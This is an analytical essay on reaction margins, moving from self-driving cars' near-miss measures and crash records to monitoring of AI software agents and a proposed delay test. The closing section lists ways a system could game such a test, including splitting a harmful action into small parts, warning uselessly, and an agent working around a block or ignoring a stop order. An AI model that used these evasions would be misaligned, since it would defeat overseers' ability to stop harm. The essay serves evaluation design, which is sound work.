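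The episode is good evidence that excessive caution burdens other people too. A car that waits behind a truck for several minutes holds up everyone behind it, and a car that keeps starting and abandoning a lane change is hard for other drivers to predict.

The complaints don't show that Waymo's cars now leave others too little time. They are anecdotes, and some concern traffic law or courtesy more than reaction time. Whether a manoeuvre is legal doesn't determine how much time it leaves others. An illegal U-turn on an empty street, for example, may leave everyone ample time. The pedestrian had already cleared the front of the car, so he may not have needed to react. Waymo's favourable crash record doesn't settle the question either, because it combines driving from several years.

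Assertive driving and generous margins can also go together. A car that indicates early, chooses a long gap and moves over in one smooth motion is assertive, and it gives the driver behind more time to react than a car that hesitates and then darts in. If Waymo made its cars more decisive in this way, other drivers may have gained time, but if it only lowered the penalty for making others brake, they probably lost some.

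## Measuring the margin left to others

Researchers could measure whether Waymo's more assertive cars leave other drivers more or less time to react. Crash counts are too coarse for this, because a driver can lose almost the whole reaction margin and still brake in time, so traffic researchers also measure how close two road users came to colliding.

### Near-miss measures

Suppose a car pulls out 20 metres ahead of another, and the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is 2 seconds. To avoid a crash, the driver behind has to match the other car's speed before the gap runs out, which takes a steady deceleration of

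required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

That is 2.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle braking. But it assumes that the driver brakes at once.

| Time until the brakes take effect | Gap left | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

A car on a dry road can brake at about 7 metres per second squared, so only 1.3 of the 2 seconds are available for reacting. Time to collision also fails to measure the margin between two cars travelling 3 metres apart at the same speed, because their gap isn't closing.

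When two road users' paths cross, researchers use *post-encroachment time* (PET), the time between one leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. Suppose a self-driving car turns left across a lane and clears it after 2.5 seconds, and an oncoming driver was 40 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second, when the turn began. If the driver doesn't brake, the PET is 0.2 seconds. If the driver starts braking after one second, the PET is 0.6 seconds with braking at 3 metres per second squared and 1.4 seconds with braking at 4.4.

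The harder the other driver has to brake, the safer the encounter looks when measured by post-encroachment time (PET), because PET reflects what both drivers did. To find out how much margin the turning car left the other driver, a researcher has to calculate the deceleration required from the moment the turn became visible, allowing for a response time.

### The University of Michigan's driving tests

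In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing safety tests check whether a car's equipment works but not whether its driving creates hazards for others. They want tests to cover both how a car reacts to danger and how it affects the traffic around it. For example, when a self-driving car brakes hard, the assessment should consider whether the vehicle behind could hit it.

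In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published results for Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested 14 driving skills in 783 simulated situations and ran each situation three times. A single collision meant failing that skill.

They set the risk level of most situations by comparing how hard Autoware's car had to brake or accelerate with what human drivers do in recorded traffic. When another car cuts in, for instance, about 10 per cent of human braking is harder than 1.96 metres per second squared, and about 1 per cent is harder than 4.41. Braking below the first value counts as low risk, between the two as medium, and above the second as high. On this scale, the 20-metre gap above is medium risk for a driver who brakes at once and high risk for one who takes a second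 to react.

For runs without a collision, Liu and colleagues graded the car's behaviour from aggressive to ultra-conservative. A PET under 1 second counts as aggressive, 1.5 to 2 seconds as normal, and 5 seconds or more as ultra-conservative. If several measures give different grades, the most aggressive grade applies.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. In simulated city traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. In the tests it passed, it was usually too cautious. It typically stayed 8.5 seconds behind the car ahead, although 0.9 to 2.2 seconds is normal.

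Eleven of the tests examine how the car responds to something, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a vehicle that cuts in. Only three have the car start a manoeuvre that others may have to respond to, and Autoware failed all three.

| Test | Runs with a collision | Shortest PET in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 7 of 273 | 0 s |
| Right turn | 36 of 111 | 4.3 s |
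| Merging into a roundabout | 8 of 120 | 4.5 s |

In the right turns without a collision, when Autoware's car turned first, the other car was sometimes only a metre from the point where their paths crossed. PET makes the margin in these turns look generous, probably because the run ended before the other car reached that point.

In 34 of the 36 right-turn collisions, Autoware's car had stopped by the end of the run, which suggests that the other car ran into it. Autoware's car typically did most of its braking in the last second, so a driver watching would have seen it rolling towards their lane with little sign that it was about to stop.

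Even in these three tests, the risk level depends on what Autoware's car has to do, not on what the other driver has to do. In two roundabout situations from another test, Autoware's car passed just ahead of a merging car, then braked to about half a metre per second within 2 seconds, and the merging car hit it from behind in all six runs. Both situations still counted as low-risk, because Autoware's car needed only a gentle manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

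A test of reaction margins could rate each turn, merge or stop an automated car makes by how hard the *other* driver would have to brake after a realistic delay. This would be a small change for Liu and colleagues, who already use 1.5 seconds as a typical human delay when they judge how promptly Autoware brakes, and who have the data on how hard people normally brake.

### Waymo's crash record

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

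| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Standing to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars | 1 |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile. Their rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but that figure is based on few crashes.

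Raw crash reports are a poor basis for comparing self-driving cars with ordinary ones. IIHS notes that people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies testing self-driving cars long had to report even a scraped undercarriage. It judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 per cent of the companies' 736 crashes on public roads. Critics can cite a much worse figure for self-driving cars, but it is old and subject to the same reporting problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, quote a 2017 estimate that self-driving cars drove 42,017 miles between crashes, against about 500,000 for ordinary cars.

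None of these figures measures how much time the drivers behind had to react. A fleet can have few crashes overall and still brake in ways that leave those drivers too little time. The descriptions of three of the 78 crashes suggest this might have happened. One Waymo braked for a dog, one stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and one started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights.

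Stopping in the wrong place can also leave others too little time, even if the car stops gently. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for motorways took a wrong route onto one and stopped in the right-hand lane, 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. Over two minutes later, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. However long the Waymo had been there, each driver coming down the ramp had only the time between noticing it and reaching it. A driver who noticed it only at the end of the ramp, at 20 metres per second, would have reached it in 1.5 seconds.

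### What would show that sudden braking was the cause

Some of the 24 crashes at signs and lights may still have involved sudden braking, since a Waymo that was standing when it was hit may have stopped only a moment earlier. Suppose a driver follows a Waymo at 15 metres per second with a one-second gap, needs 1.5 seconds to respond and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the Waymo brakes at 3, the cars never come closer than 8 metres. If it brakes at 7, the driver hits it at about 40 kilometres per hour just after it has come to a standstill, so a crash report could accurately describe the Waymo as stopped.

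*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless cars from all the companies that report to the US government with human-driven cars. In every rear-end crash between two cars, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to being struck is 1 for human drivers. For driverless cars in serious crashes, the ratio was 0.12, so they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

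This ratio doesn't distinguish careful driving from abrupt braking. Suppose that over the same distance, human-driven cars hit others ten times and are hit ten times, one driverless fleet hits others once and is hit eight times, and another hits others twice and is hit sixteen times. The two fleets have the same ratio, but the second is hit more often than human-driven cars. Jang acknowledges this problem and checks for it. Driverless cars were standing still in 52 per cent of the serious rear-end crashes, against 65 per cent for human-driven cars, which Jang takes as a sign that driving style isn't distorting the ratio. That seems too reassuring, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the next one hits it.

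Stronger evidence would include

- how often other vehicles hit Waymos from behind per mile, compared with human-driven cars on the same roads
- the Waymo's speed over the last ten seconds, and how long it had been standing
- how closely the other driver was following, and when they braked
- what the Waymo was braking for
- how often Waymos brake just as hard without a crash.

An investigator could then simulate the same situation with gentler braking. If the crash no longer happens and there was nothing in the road, the hard braking was a cause, even if the other driver was following too closely. If a child had run out, the hard braking may still have contributed to the crash, but it was the right choice.

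The companies probably have most of these data in their cars' recordings. Their written accounts are a weaker source. When Jang had a language model read these accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle.

Other drivers' behaviour around Waymos also complicates the comparison. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that people cut in closer in front of a Waymo than a human-driven car, with a median gap of 7.58 metres against 9.57. Researchers who count small gaps around Waymos could therefore blame the Waymo for gaps that other people chose. If the Waymo then brakes to restore its distance, the cut-in also leaves the driver behind it less time to react.

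*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) points out that delays add up along a line of cars, so the driver who runs out of time may also be further back. In one of the 78 crashes, the vehicle that was hit was two places behind the Waymo.

### When should someone have stepped in?

Software agents have no agreed equivalent of time to collision, but some researchers have started to measure whether warnings come early enough. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of detected harmful runs in which a monitor raises the alarm within a set number of steps after the agent goes wrong. Two kinds of monitor differed fourfold on this measure, a gap that ordinary accuracy scores did not show.

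The measure leaves out the runs that a monitor misses. A monitor that caught one harmful run in a hundred, but caught it immediately, would score 100 per cent. The measure also counts steps instead of time, and an agent can do irreversible harm in its first wrong step.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors can predict whether a run will fail after seeing longer and longer parts of it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, monitors scored between 0.53 and 0.82 on programming tasks and 0.54 and 0.65 on customer-service tasks. Even a correct prediction of failure does not establish when someone has to act.

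One could ask people to mark that moment. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three trained annotators the same instructions and the same recording of a coding agent that took 56 actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions as needing intervention. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Their agreement on when to step in was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also didn't agree on what to do, for example whether to pause the agent or have it reconsider its approach.

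One recording with three annotators can't show how much people disagree in general. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so perhaps nobody needed to step in. People would probably agree more about an agent that was about to delete a live database. Still, the result weakens the case for training agents on recordings in which someone has marked the right moments to pause. A developer who tried this would at least need several annotators per recording and a measure of how much they disagreed.

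### Replaying a run with one action changed

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid the need for such labels by testing whether an intervention works. Their agents do simulated office work for an online shop, such as paying refunds. When one fails,

1. the software restores everything to its state just before a chosen step
2. another AI model replaces the agent's action at that step with a different one
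3. the same agent continues from there, five times
4. the researchers subtract the success rate of five runs that restart at the same step with the original action.

The last step matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. A correction can also do harm. In one run, the agent failed all five times after a model changed the amount of a refund, but succeeded three times out of five with its original action.

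A model given the whole failed run could often repair it. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. Canale and Soulis also tested live supervisors, which were shown each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened and could replace one action per run. The supervisors weren't told whether the run would fail. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty to discourage needless ones. The best two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained 29 and 28 points after the penalty.

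Skill at explaining failures did not guarantee skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points with hindsight but by only 31 as a live supervisor, before any deduction for interventions. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference.

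Replay may also explain some of the annotators' disagreement. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. A supervisor could fix this either by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by correcting the amount at step 40. For measuring a reaction margin, it is most useful to find the last moment when a correction still works, because the time available to react ends there.

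ReplayRCA makes the agent wait for the supervisor to finish each check, so it doesn't measure time. DeepSeek wrote about 8,700 tokens (pieces of words) per check and GPT-6.1 Sol about 1,000. At 100 tokens a second, a check would take DeepSeek about 87 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol about 10. If the agent kept working during checks, DeepSeek could easily lose its lead.

### A delay test

The following test is a synthesis of these methods, and nobody has run it. It measures how many harms people could still prevent if they responded at realistic speeds:

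1. Collect actions that lead to harm when nobody responds, from recordings or simulations.
2. Restore the situation at the moment the action, or a usable warning of it, becomes visible.
3. Let the system continue, and add a suitable response after a delay.
4. Repeat this with delays that match how long real people or machines take, including the slowest.
5. Replay each case without a response as well, to find out how often the harm would have happened anyway.

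The result is

share still preventable = harms that the delayed responses prevent / harms that happen without a response

About 32 per cent of drivers would avoid hitting the car that pulls out 20 metres ahead, and 88 per cent would if the gap were 30 metres. These figures assume the real drivers' response times from the training example (a median of 1.2 seconds), the same brake lag of 0.3 seconds, and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The time to collision rises only from 2 seconds to 3 with the longer gap, which gives little idea of how much safer it is.

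Two hypothetical software agents each make 100 harmful deletions. Agent A has a stop button that works on nearly everything, but the agent deletes quickly. Agent B keeps most files recoverable for a while but can't restore some kinds of data.

| Delay before the response takes effect | Harms prevented, agent A | Harms prevented, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 70 |
| 10 minutes | 15 | 65 |
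| 1 hour | 5 | 50 |

A test in which reviewers respond instantly would favour agent A. But if a quarter of reviewers take a minute, half take ten minutes and a quarter take an hour, they prevent about 19 per cent of the harms from agent A and 63 per cent of those from agent B.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the person notices the problem and picks the right response. If reviewers recognise only 65 per cent of the errors, as they did with the better of two displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, the figure falls to about 41 per cent. The test complements time-to-review-and-patch, which covers only the required time, and FeAR, which counts only options.

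Restoring a situation is easiest for software in a closed test environment. A tester can't take back an email to a real customer, and the result of a traffic simulation depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. The system under test should also keep running after someone responds, because it might work around a block or carry on after an order to stop.

### Ways to game the test

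A company that wanted a better score without giving anyone more time could do so in several ways:

- **Warn early but uselessly.** An agent could announce every morning that it may delete some files that day. The clock should start only when the warning tells people enough to act on.
- **Warn all the time.** An alarm that never stops is never late. Modgil tested triggers based on an agent's simulated frustration, and they fired on 39 to 83 per cent of its actions. The test should limit false alarms, as Zhao and colleagues do in one of their tests, or charge for them, as Canale and Soulis do.
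- **Use quick responders.** Simulated reviewers who are always at their desks will prevent nearly everything.
- **Leave out the fastest harms.** If the score covers only harms that an instant response could prevent, a system can improve it by making more of its harms impossible to stop. The denominator should include them all.
- **Split up an action.** Four hundred small deletions may each fall below the threshold for harm.
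- **Shift the problem to someone else.** A car can protect the people in front by braking so hard that the driver behind has no time, so the test has to cover everyone nearby.
- **Do nothing.** A car that never merges leaves other drivers all the time they need. Testers should report how much of its task a system completes alongside the score.

A system can also pick up a shortcut in the test cases. Zhao and colleagues found that in one of their six sources of test data, a rule based only on the order of items in a list identified all 510 excessive permissions without error. Outside testers should therefore choose the harms and the delays, and replace the cases regularly.
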